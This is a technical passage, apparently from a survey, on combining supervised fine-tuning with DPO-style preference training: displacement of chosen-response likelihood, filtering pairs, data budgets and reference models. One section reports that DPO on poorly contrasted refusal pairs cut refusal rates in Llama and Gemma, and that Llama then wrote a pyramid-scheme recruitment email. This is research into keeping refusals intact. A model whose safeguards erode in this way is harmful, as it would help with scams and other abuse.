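The usual argument for the SFT term assumes that a model should keep chosen responses likely. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested that assumption on Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback and a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, and a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the margin is large enough. They tried six settings of each method and measured the models repeatedly during one pass through the data.

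To judge quality, they used a reward model to score answers to 433 private prompts covering coding, reasoning and other tasks. They subtracted the score of a competitor's answer, usually GPT-3.5-Turbo's, from each score and converted the difference into a win probability with the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry model.

Win probability was highest when the likelihood of chosen responses was moderate, and a curve with one peak fitted the measurements about 25% more closely than a straight line. The models that gave chosen responses the highest likelihood and rejected ones the lowest did not perform best. Answer length does not explain the result, because Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between length and likelihood.

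Part of the peak in win probability may simply reflect the course of training. DPO usually makes chosen responses less likely as training continues, so early checkpoints assign them high likelihood but have barely learned the preferences, and late checkpoints assign them low likelihood and are damaged by overtraining. Win probability would then peak at intermediate likelihoods even if likelihood had no effect on quality.

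Shi and colleagues' runs with an SFT term are better evidence because they change likelihood more directly. The runs used DPO with three values of beta and four SFT weights for each. Changing the weight affected the quality and diversity of the answers when it changed the likelihood of chosen responses, but hardly affected performance when the likelihood hardly changed. Shi and colleagues conclude that the SFT term is a tool for adjusting likelihood, and that a developer can set it too high or too low.

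They attribute the peak to a trade-off between diversity and recall. Models that gave chosen responses lower likelihood used a wider range of word sequences across their answers, which was associated with better scores early in training. Models that kept chosen responses likely did better on the factual recall tests NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. This held when GPT-4o judged the answers instead of a program that counts matching words, so it does not just reflect differences in phrasing.

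Outputs can become too diverse, and Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs of this. One is a fall in entropy over the ten most likely next tokens. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. Suppose the chosen response's next token has probability 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2. The entropy is 0.72 bits. If training lowers the chosen token to 0.5, entropy rises to its maximum of 1 bit. If the chosen token then falls to 0.1, the alternative has 0.9 and entropy drops to 0.47 bits. A fall in entropy after a rise shows that the model has begun to give alternatives more probability than the chosen response. In the DPO and IPO runs, this reversal often came at about the same time as the peak in win probability.

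The other sign is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens. This happened with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising while answers got worse. Probability was shifting to thousands of unlikely tokens, which makes the output more random and can cause a model to switch languages mid-answer.

A developer can compute both quantities during training without a judge. Shi and colleagues suggest using them to decide when to stop, or to adjust the SFT weight as training proceeds. The evidence for the two signs is the shape of the training curves, so it is unclear how often a developer who followed them would stop at the right time. The study also measures quality with one closed reward model, whose preferences may differ from those of human readers.

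### Why reasoning and chat might differ

In Iterative RPO, a program has confirmed that every model-written chosen solution reaches the correct final answer, so most of these solutions are worth copying. A chosen response in UltraFeedback has only scored higher than another response, so it may be mediocre. This difference may explain the larger gains in reasoning, but none of these experiments tested that explanation by varying only the quality of the chosen responses.

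Another conjecture is that drift harms reasoning more than chat. A chat answer can lose probability to a good paraphrase with no harm to the reader, but in a calculation, a small shift towards a wrong number can make every later step wrong. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the whole solution is right 82% of the time. At 95% per step, this drops to 60%. A modest correction from the SFT term could therefore have a large effect on accuracy, but none of these studies measured errors step by step.

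The SFT term's harm to chat performance has a firmer basis. The gradient analysis showed that the term narrows the margin on exactly the pairs where plain DPO would make the chosen response less likely. A heavy weight therefore slows the preference learning that chat benchmarks reward. The Llama run that fell to a 4.1% win rate is a likely example. This mechanism explains the damage from large weights, but not why small ones bring so little benefit.

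The SFT term may also have different effects in the two kinds of reasoning experiment. In Iterative RPO, it teaches the model correct solutions to mathematical problems. Meng and colleagues used preference pairs that covered general chat, so an SFT term could teach the model little new mathematics and more likely limited how much it forgot. This explanation for the preserved GSM8K scores is a conjecture, and KTO's good result without an SFT term makes it less certain.

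These studies differ in model size and in the source of their training responses, as well as in task. The strongest reasoning result comes from a 70-billion-parameter model trained on its own responses, whereas most of the chat results come from models a tenth that size trained on responses from elsewhere. The source of the responses does not explain the different results by itself. In Meng and colleagues' Instruct experiments, both models generated their own pairs, yet plain DPO lowered Mistral's GSM8K score by 0.2 points and Llama's by 18.9.

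## How the choice of preference pairs decides whether an SFT term is needed

DPO can affect two models very differently even when each is trained on preference pairs it wrote itself, so who wrote the responses can't be the only factor. A refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that the contrast between the responses in each pair also matters a great deal.

### Training a model to refuse

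One experiment used DPO to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, although both already refused most of them. It used 435 of the 450 unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench, with 15% held out for testing. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both had the same label, a general reward model picked the chosen one.

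Training made one pass over about 370 pairs, roughly a dozen updates, and had the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. In both of its original responses to one prompt, Llama had refused, in almost the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after DPO it wrote the email.

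In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. On these pairs, DPO pushed one refusal down in favour of another, much as it had pushed "Never" below "No" in the single-token experiments, and the lost probability went to compliant responses. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases the refusal rate fell as it had on the full dataset.

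Few pairs can have contained information about whether to refuse. If 74.4% of Llama's sampled responses were refusals, and both responses were refusals in at least 70% of pairs, then at most about 9% of pairs contained one refusal and one compliant response. In another 21% to 26%, both responses complied, so the chosen response answered an unsafe request. These figures are rough because the models generated the pairs with more randomness than they used when Razin and colleagues measured refusal rates.

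### Three remedies

The first remedy was to add an SFT term. Razin and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. The second was to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES score, which measures how similar a pair's hidden embeddings are. The third was to replace the pairs. SORRY-Bench includes human-labelled responses from a varied set of models, so the researchers could pair a random refusal with a random non-refusal for every prompt.

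All three prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. The table shows the change in the log-probability of chosen responses, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

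Much of the displacement remained after filtering, yet the filtered models refused more often than the models trained with the SFT term, whose chosen responses had become more likely. So the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses was not enough by itself to cause the damage. Low-scoring pairs tend to contain a refusal and a compliant answer. Making the compliant answer less likely probably moves probability to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless.

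The SFT term keeps the chosen responses likely whatever they contain. By the estimate above, a model that reproduced Llama's chosen responses exactly would refuse at most about 79% of the time, barely more than before training, and would learn to comply with the remaining requests. Filtering instead addresses the cause of the harm by removing the pairs that made refusals less likely for no good reason.

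The comparison has several limitations. The filtered run used 5 per cent of 370 pairs, or about 18. That is less than one batch of 32, so by the stated settings the run made a single update. Less training could explain part of the smaller displacement, though not the rise in refusals. The human-labelled runs used one-fifth the learning rate of the others. Gemma's best SFT weight was the largest tried, so a larger weight might have done better. Razin and colleagues also scored the models only on unsafe prompts, where a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

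### What a filter throws away

Discarding 95% of the pairs did little harm in this experiment because most of them contained no useful information about refusing. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. However, a developer who keeps only 5% has to collect and label 100,000 pairs to end up with 5,000.

Looking for contrasting responses when building the pairs can take less work, as in Iterative RPO, which paired correct solutions with wrong ones. For an unsafe prompt, a developer could sample responses until the model has produced both a refusal and a compliant answer. If the model never complies, the prompt yields no pair, but there is also little reason to train on it further.

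In general chat no such label exists, and filtering can remove useful data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the CHES filter to UltraFeedback with a Llama-3-8B model. Plain DPO on all pairs reached a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Using the filter to keep 90% of the pairs lowered the rate to 8.1%, and keeping 50% lowered it to 6.2%.

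MixDPO uses the difficult pairs for SFT instead of discarding them. It measures difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings. It runs DPO on the pairs with a clear gap, starting with the widest, and then SFT on the chosen responses of the rest. With about 12% of UltraFeedback in the SFT group, the win rate rose to 14.4%.

The result is sensitive to that share. When the threshold was moved so that about half the pairs went to SFT, the win rate fell to 3.8%, about where the model had started. On Arena-Hard, even the best version scored 16.6%, below plain DPO's 20.4%. These results therefore support using SFT on a small group of pairs at most, and only for some benchmarks. On the refusal data, the method would also have taught the model to comply, because it would have applied SFT to pairs with two compliant answers.

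A small rating gap is also different from a high CHES score. Two essays with the same rating can have hardly a sentence in common, and two calculations that differ by one digit can deserve opposite ratings. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that several works attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity in different ways. If filtering pairs by one measure works, that doesn't show that filtering by another will.

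### Chosen responses that are worth copying

Distinct pairs can still have poor chosen responses, which limit what an SFT term can teach. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that a poor chosen response does more harm than a good rejected one. A model trained away from one good response usually has many others to give, but making a poor response more likely takes probability from other responses, including better ones.

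Their method removes such pairs during training. Before each pass through the data, the model writes a response to every prompt, and a reward model scores it along with the dataset's chosen response. If the model's own response scores higher, the pair is permanently removed. This improved on plain DPO on two datasets for Pythia models, a family of small open models. The filter removes many borderline pairs because it compares the chosen response with a single sample. A chosen response exactly as good as the model's typical output has an even chance of removal at each check, so only about one in eight such pairs would survive three checks.

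Morimura and colleagues also found that poor text hurts DPO more than RLHF, probably because RLHF trains the policy on text it generates, while DPO trains it on text from the dataset.

Their argument assumes that DPO makes chosen responses more likely. When displacement prevents this, a poor chosen response does less of the harm they describe. An SFT term pushes the likelihood of chosen responses back up, which also restores the harm, so checking those responses matters more when the term is added. A developer could also apply the same test to the SFT term alone, because a pair whose chosen response is worse than the model's own output can still provide a useful contrast for DPO, even if that response is not worth imitating.

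DPO without an SFT term also depends heavily on the chosen responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses ranked by a reward model. When the best response was chosen and the worst rejected, the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 36.5%. Changing only the rejected response, to the second best, lowered the win rate to 33.6%, whereas changing only the chosen response, to the second worst, lowered it to 25.8%.

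The quality of the chosen responses mattered more than the quality gap within each pair. Nearly doubling the gap in reward score while keeping the chosen responses the same added 1.4 points, whereas using better chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another. Each score is an average of three runs, which makes these differences more reliable than most in this field.

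### Why DPO can go beyond its chosen responses

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses set a ceiling on performance. Their own theory supports a weaker claim. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and suppose that each pair draws one response from each independently. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

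If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the exact DPO solution is $\pi_w$, the same distribution that SFT on the chosen responses targets. A smaller beta moves the DPO solution further from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often, and the first makes up 60% of the chosen responses. The SFT target gives the first answer 60% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the exact DPO solution gives it about 98% of the time, because it raises the ratios of chosen to reference probability, 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, to the tenth power.

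An SFT term pulls this policy back towards 60%. If the first answer really is better, the term lowers the quality of the responses. If annotators chose it slightly more often only because it was longer, the term limits how far DPO exaggerates their preference for length. This may be why Olmo 3 could benefit from DPO on responses that it did not benefit from imitating.

Neither the SFT loss nor the preference loss can be relied on to teach a good response that is missing from the data. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a DPO step leaves the probability of such a response unchanged to first order if training can adjust each response's probability independently. Real models share parameters across responses, so the probabilities of unseen responses do change, but the pairs do not control whether they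 rise or fall. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend collecting new pairs from an improved model between rounds of training.

Their theorem also shows which chosen responses should become less likely. With independent responses, DPO raises a response's probability when it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model predicts. At the start of training, the DPO model predicts an even chance for every comparison. If a dataset compares several responses to one prompt, a response that wins one comparison and loses two should therefore become less likely, even though it is the chosen response in one pair. An SFT term would train the model to imitate it because of that one win.

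### The model's own responses and outside ones

Imitation adds the most when the chosen responses come from a person or a stronger model, since they can contain things that the model would rarely write. But if the rejected responses come from the model being trained, DPO may already do the imitating. The reason is that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples:

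$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

If every pair has the same weight $w$, the gradient terms that lower the probability of the rejected responses cancel on average, leaving only the terms that raise the probability of the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues prove that for a small beta, the DPO gradient is then close to the SFT gradient plus a weak term that pulls the model towards the reference model.

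They tested this by keeping the best responses as the chosen responses and sampling the rejected ones from the current model throughout training. This reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen responses. Accuracy on GSM8K was 79.7% versus 79.5%, and the win rate on a second dataset was 19.0% versus 18.7%. With pairs like these, an SFT term would mostly act like a higher learning rate. *Agentic-DPO* made this point about the first step, and it holds for longer if the developer keeps sampling new rejected responses.

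The same equation shows that training a model on random samples of its own output teaches it nothing on average. When the model also wrote the chosen responses, the effect of the SFT term therefore depends on how the developer selected them. In Iterative RPO, a program selected correct solutions, and the SFT term trained the model to produce more of them. In the refusal data, most pairs contained two refusals or two compliant answers, so the SFT term could offset the displacement but could teach the model little new about refusing.

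On-policy data can help without an SFT term. Pan and colleagues replaced some of their preference pairs with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself. When the chosen responses were good, a 10% share of such pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. When they were poor, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. A 20% share did no better in either case. The mixture with good chosen responses also raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.9.

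These gains and the collapse in refusals both came from on-policy data, so sampling responses from the model isn't inherently safe or harmful. The human-labelled refusal pairs came entirely from sources other than the model, and their chosen responses became more likely, probably because each pair contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer.

### What to measure before training

If a task has a clear criterion, such as refusing or reaching the correct answer, the easiest check is to compute the share of pairs in which both responses meet it or both fail. Doing this for the refusal data would have revealed the problem before training began. The check is not sufficient for reasoning tasks, because plain DPO caused displacement on GSM8K even though every pair contained a correct and a wrong solution.

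DPO already needs the log-probabilities of both responses under the starting model, so it takes little extra work to use them to check how far the data are from what the model would write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared log-probabilities on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and every starting model tested gave higher probabilities to its own responses than to outside ones. Squeezing is a risk when the rejected responses are very unlikely, and an SFT term will pull the model away from its reference if the chosen responses are very unlikely.

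Pang, Zhu and colleagues computed CHES scores for UltraFeedback in 50 minutes on eight H100 processors. The score ranks pairs within a dataset, but no known threshold separates safe pairs from harmful ones. Razin and colleagues found their limit of 15% by training at several settings.

A developer can check more directly by computing the gradient ratio $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle / \|g_+\|^2$ for a few hundred pairs. If the ratio is below 1 for nearly all pairs, there is little for an SFT term to correct at the start of training. If it is often above 1, the formula for lambda gives a first estimate of the weight needed. This calculation leaves out the effects of pairs on one another, which can be large. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely, but a step on many pairs at once made many chosen responses less likely.

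A short pilot run can show whether the lost probability will go to good responses or bad ones, which none of these measurements can. The run can be short because about a dozen updates were enough to more than halve Llama's refusal rate. Afterward, the developer has the model answer some of the training prompts and compares the answers with those from before the run. If chosen responses have lost probability but the answers are as good as before, the SFT term may be unnecessary. If the answers are worse, the next step is to look at the pairs that caused the change, because an SFT term would also train the model on their chosen responses.

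## How much supervised fine-tuning to do before preference training

A developer who starts from a pretrained model has to decide how many demonstrations to train it on before DPO. Each demonstration costs money that could be spent on preference pairs instead. But SFT produces a starting policy that can already write responses of the right kind, and this model normally also serves as DPO's reference model.

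The value of beta and the choice of preference pairs matter most when the base model rarely writes the desired kind of response. Suppose it solves problems step by step once in 10,000 attempts, and annotators prefer step-by-step solutions to bare answers in 75% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards for the two styles then differ by log 3. With beta at 1, the exact DPO solution triples the odds of a step-by-step solution, so the model still writes one only about three times in 10,000. With beta at 0.1, it multiplies the odds by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, and the model works step by step about 86% of the time. Preference pairs can therefore teach a new style in principle, but only if they contrast it with the old one. If both responses in every pair are step-by-step solutions, the DPO loss does not favour that style over bare answers.

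### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues made more than 1,000 training runs to find how best to divide a fixed number of annotated examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. Their budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with demonstrations making up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each. They mainly trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and repeated the experiment on smaller models, down to 1 billion parameters. Each run covered one of four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions or solving school mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o to judge the summaries and helpful answers against reference answers, and tested instruction following with IFEval and mathematics with GSM8K.

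With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, SFT followed by DPO worked better, and the best share of preference pairs often grew with the budget. The paper suggests about three pairs for every demonstration. Replacing DPO with KTO gave a similar pattern. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

How training examples are divided between demonstrations and preference pairs could matter more than how many there are. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%. The smaller set contains 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs, and the larger one contains 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. Most of the extra examples were demonstrations, and they made almost no difference, which suggests that on a narrow task more demonstrations soon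 stop helping.

These budgets are based on equal prices for demonstrations and pairs. At the GPT-4o prices given earlier, $10 buys either about 4,300 demonstrations or 1,000 demonstrations and 7,000 pairs. The prices are closer for human annotation, for which Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per pair. They recalculated their results for mathematics and instruction following at price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. At most of these ratios, pairs were the better purchase after some initial SFT. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they cost much less than pairs.

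All runs used LoRA and two passes over the data, and the main DPO runs fixed beta at 0.1. The two stages used different prompts because sharing them had given worse results in early experiments.

### Preference training from the base model

When Raghavendra and colleagues skipped SFT, DPO did little or nothing for the smaller models on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT demonstrations fixed most of these weaknesses, with gains of 15 to 20% on tests such as GSM8K.

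To see what had gone wrong, they read 50 answers from each of several Llama models. The base model often gave an answer with no working. On a problem about the price of a pair of boots, it answered $200 when the correct price was $104. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it wrote numbered steps but soon repeated one wrong line over and over. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, it set out the steps properly but subtracted $5 where it should have added it. Adding DPO on 9,000 preference pairs after SFT produced the correct answer. Average answer lengths fit this example. Answers in the training data had about 457 characters, compared with 446 from the model trained with both stages and 568 from the model trained with DPO alone.

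Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the failure to the distance between step-by-step reasoning and the base model's usual answers, since DPO penalises moves away from the reference model. They support this with their finding that lowering beta improved mathematics slightly. But the example at the start of this section shows that a beta of 0.1 already allows a very large change of style. The preference pairs suggest another explanation. A Llama model that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations wrote both responses in each mathematics pair, so many pairs probably contrasted two step-by-step solutions, although GPT-4o's grades did take the format into account.

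This choice of data also favoured the runs with SFT, because their models trained on pairs close to what they would write themselves, while the base model trained on pairs from a model unlike it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of skipping SFT from the effect of this mismatch. The runs without SFT also relied on demonstrations indirectly, because the model that wrote their mathematics pairs had been trained on 1,000 of them.

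### Losses designed to skip the SFT stage

ORPO, which adds a preference loss on odds to an SFT loss, is meant to work directly on a base model. So is aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), whose preference part is

$$-\log P(y_w) - \log\big(1 - P(y_l)\big)$$

$P$ is again the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. ASFT separately raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, whereas ORPO's preference term acts on the gap between the two responses.

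In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether these losses work better after an SFT stage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and used UltraFeedback for both stages, so the extra stage added no new dataset.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
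| SFT, then ORPO | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| ASFT from the base model | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ASFT | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ASFT without its SFT term | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Adding an SFT stage alone did not help either loss. Results improved when Gorbatovski and colleagues also removed the SFT term from the second stage. The comparison does not include a run with neither the SFT stage nor the SFT term, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the stage.

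They argue that the SFT term is redundant because the preference parts of both losses already contain $-\log P(y_w)$. This is true of ASFT. But in ORPO, another expression partly cancels it, and the preference part stays the same if the odds of both responses fall by the same factor. A simpler explanation is that the SFT term was weighted too heavily. In the runs from the base model, the best weight on the preference part was 1, the largest they tried. At that weight, if both responses start with $P$ at 0.5, training still pushes the chosen response up twice as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down.

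Gorbatovski and colleagues also added a parameter, beta, that multiplies the log-odds in the ORPO and ASFT losses. After SFT on UltraChat, a large set of chat dialogues, tuning beta raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. ORPO then scored 20.9 on Arena-Hard and DPO 19.0, each with an error range of about ±2 points. So ORPO, which was designed to make SFT unnecessary, did about as well as DPO when both were used after SFT.

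### How much SFT data is enough

The same researchers trained seven SFT models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 dialogues), then trained each model with every preference loss. With about 10% of the dialogues, every loss reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 score it had with the full set. Below 5%, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did best. The settings for each loss came from experiments with full SFT, so models with little SFT might do better with different settings.

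Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, arrived at nearly the same amount by another method. They saved checkpoints during a single SFT run on UltraChat and ran DPO from each. Scores after DPO rose quickly and had mostly levelled off by 150 SFT steps, which at their batch size of 128 is 19,200 dialogues, or about 9% of the dataset.

If 5 to 10% of UltraChat is enough fine-tuning before DPO on UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 pairs, demonstrations make up 14% to 25% of all the examples, close to the one-to-three ratio from the budget study.

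However, these scores are for chat, where SFT mostly has to teach the form of an answer. Olmo 3's developers used about 2.3 million SFT examples for their reasoning models, and the UltraChat results don't imply that a tenth of those would have been enough. Demonstrations can stay useful for much longer when they contain methods the model doesn't know.

### A case where DPO needs no SFT

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* seems to contradict the finding that DPO needs a warm start. It trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one.

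| Training | Best accuracy on development set |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

DPO alone does almost as well as SFT because the two losses are nearly the same here. With only two labels, the log-probability gap between them equals the difference between their logits, $z$. The SFT loss is then $-\log \sigma(z)$, and the DPO loss, which the study prints without a reference model, is $-\log \sigma(\beta z)$. The two would be identical at $\beta = 1$, but the study used 0.2. Both stages also learned from the same labels. The result therefore does not show whether a model that has to write whole answers can skip SFT. The differences are also small and come from single runs.

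Increasing the number of labelled training examples from 28,300 to 283,000 raised accuracy by 4.8 points, from 83.9% to 88.7%, while adding DPO to the best SFT model raised it by only 0.18 points.

The study's other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with 131 poems for training. In each preference pair, the chosen response was the original continuation and the rejected one came from the model. SFT scored about 42 on a measure of character overlap with the original. DPO added 0.19 points with 97 pairs from the same poems as SFT, and 0.28 with 65 pairs from poems left out of SFT. The SFT model's score varied by about that much between random seeds. Adding more rejected continuations for the same 65 poems, to make 325 pairs, gave no gain. Overlap with Shakespeare's wording is also a poor measure of a good continuation, so these results are weak evidence for or against DPO.

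### Changing what the SFT stage does

Ren and Sutherland propose SFT on both responses of each preference pair before DPO as a remedy for the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that both responses are often reasonably good, so SFT on both raises the probability of a wider range of suitable answers.

The one-step condition for displacement also supports this, because making the rejected response more likely tends to make its gradient smaller. The method needs no new annotation, because the preference pairs already contain both responses.

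Running SFT on the rejected responses before DPO suits some data better than others. If those responses are wrong calculations or harmful answers, SFT teaches behaviour that DPO then has to undo. If the model wrote the pairs itself, the rejected responses are already fairly likely, so there is less mismatch between the model and the data for SFT to correct.

A second proposal is to run SFT with a lower learning rate. Wang and colleagues derive it from the idea that SFT, like DPO, learns an implicit reward. They start with a policy that should match the source of the demonstrations while staying close to the base model, which here serves as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then rewrite this problem as a search for a reward function. In the notation used earlier, it becomes

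$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)\big]$$

The search thus looks for a reward that rates the demonstrations highly compared with $\beta \log Z(x)$, the best penalised reward that any policy can achieve under it. The substitution that produces DPO then leaves

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the negative SFT loss multiplied by beta. The second does not depend on the parameters being trained, so it has no gradient. Ordinary SFT therefore does nothing to keep the model close to the base model, and Wang and colleagues propose taking smaller gradient steps to keep it close.

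The derivation measures the match by total variation but omits the restriction that the simple form above then holds only if rewards lie between −½ and ½. The lower learning rate is a heuristic that does not follow from the theory, so the argument for it is mainly experimental. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after each stage, with Arena-Hard scores in the last column.

| Model | SFT learning rate | After SFT | After DPO | Arena-Hard after DPO |
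|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00002 | 5.8 | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.000005 | 6.3 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00002 | 5.7 | 15.6 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.000001 | 6.7 | 21.5 | 21.6 |

The Mistral gains are large, but the runs differed in more than learning rate. The higher-rate models were public checkpoints from the SimPO project, while Wang and colleagues trained the lower-rate ones themselves. The benefit also depended on the preference-training method. With SimPO instead of DPO, the lower rate reduced Mistral's Arena-Hard score from 22.6 to 14.9.

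Wang and colleagues also tried two SFT losses that pull the model towards the base model. Models trained with these losses scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT than with the standard loss, but slightly higher after DPO. For Mistral, the score before DPO was 6.2 or 6.5 instead of 6.7, and the score after DPO was 23.1 or 23.6 instead of 21.5. The Llama gains after DPO were below one point and could be noise. Still, an SFT model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it will do after DPO.

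### A stronger reference model

The reference model in DPO can differ from the model that training starts from. Liu, Liu and Cohan kept their two starting models and replaced the reference with a stronger chat model. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores at the best beta for each combination.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
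|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Only the 4-point gain for Mistral is clearly larger than the usual noise. Even that gain has limited practical value, because a developer with access to the stronger Mistral model could start from it instead, and it scores 20.55 without any of this training.

The best beta for that combination was 1, compared with 0.01 when the model served as its own reference. With such a high beta, the DPO loss soon flattens out, so training mainly moves the policy's margins towards those of the stronger reference model. This is close to copying how the reference ranks the responses, which would explain why the result came so near the reference's score.

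Borrowing rankings would be more useful with the 70-billion-parameter model, which takes much more compute to run than a 7-billion one. The larger model scored 34.40, but using it as the reference raised Tulu's score by only 0.7 points over the usual setup and lowered Mistral's by 0.9. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, an earlier model in the same family as Llama 3. Four combinations are too few to establish this, but they do show that DPO can be run with two models that split text into different tokens, because it needs only the log-probability of each whole response.

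### Where the stages earn their cost

The budget study found SFT essential before DPO in mathematics, but in Iterative RPO, an SFT stage before plain DPO lowered mathematics scores. The budget study began with base models, while Iterative RPO began with a chat model that had already gone through SFT and so had little left to learn from another round of imitation.

The studies also seem to disagree about how many demonstrations are needed. About 1,000 helped a lot in the budget study, while the UltraChat experiments needed 10,000 to 20,000. The difference probably comes mostly from the range of tasks. The budget study trained each model on one task, with a single answer format in mathematics, whereas a chat model has to handle many kinds of request.

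For a base model and a narrow task, the first 1,000 or so examples should therefore be demonstrations, and most of any further budget should go to preference pairs. This applies most clearly to summarising, helpfulness and following instructions. Preference training helps less in mathematics, so SFT alone is a reasonable choice there if correct solutions are cheap to obtain. For classification with fixed labels, pairs built from those labels add no information, so the money is better spent on more labels.

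Once the preference pairs exist, a developer can find the right amount of SFT by running DPO from several SFT checkpoints and comparing the results. This is cheap for models of this size. Raghavendra and colleagues report that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on hardware that rents for $1.75 an hour, and that 10,000 preference annotations from GPT-4o cost $11.

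## Training on demonstrations and preferences together or in turn

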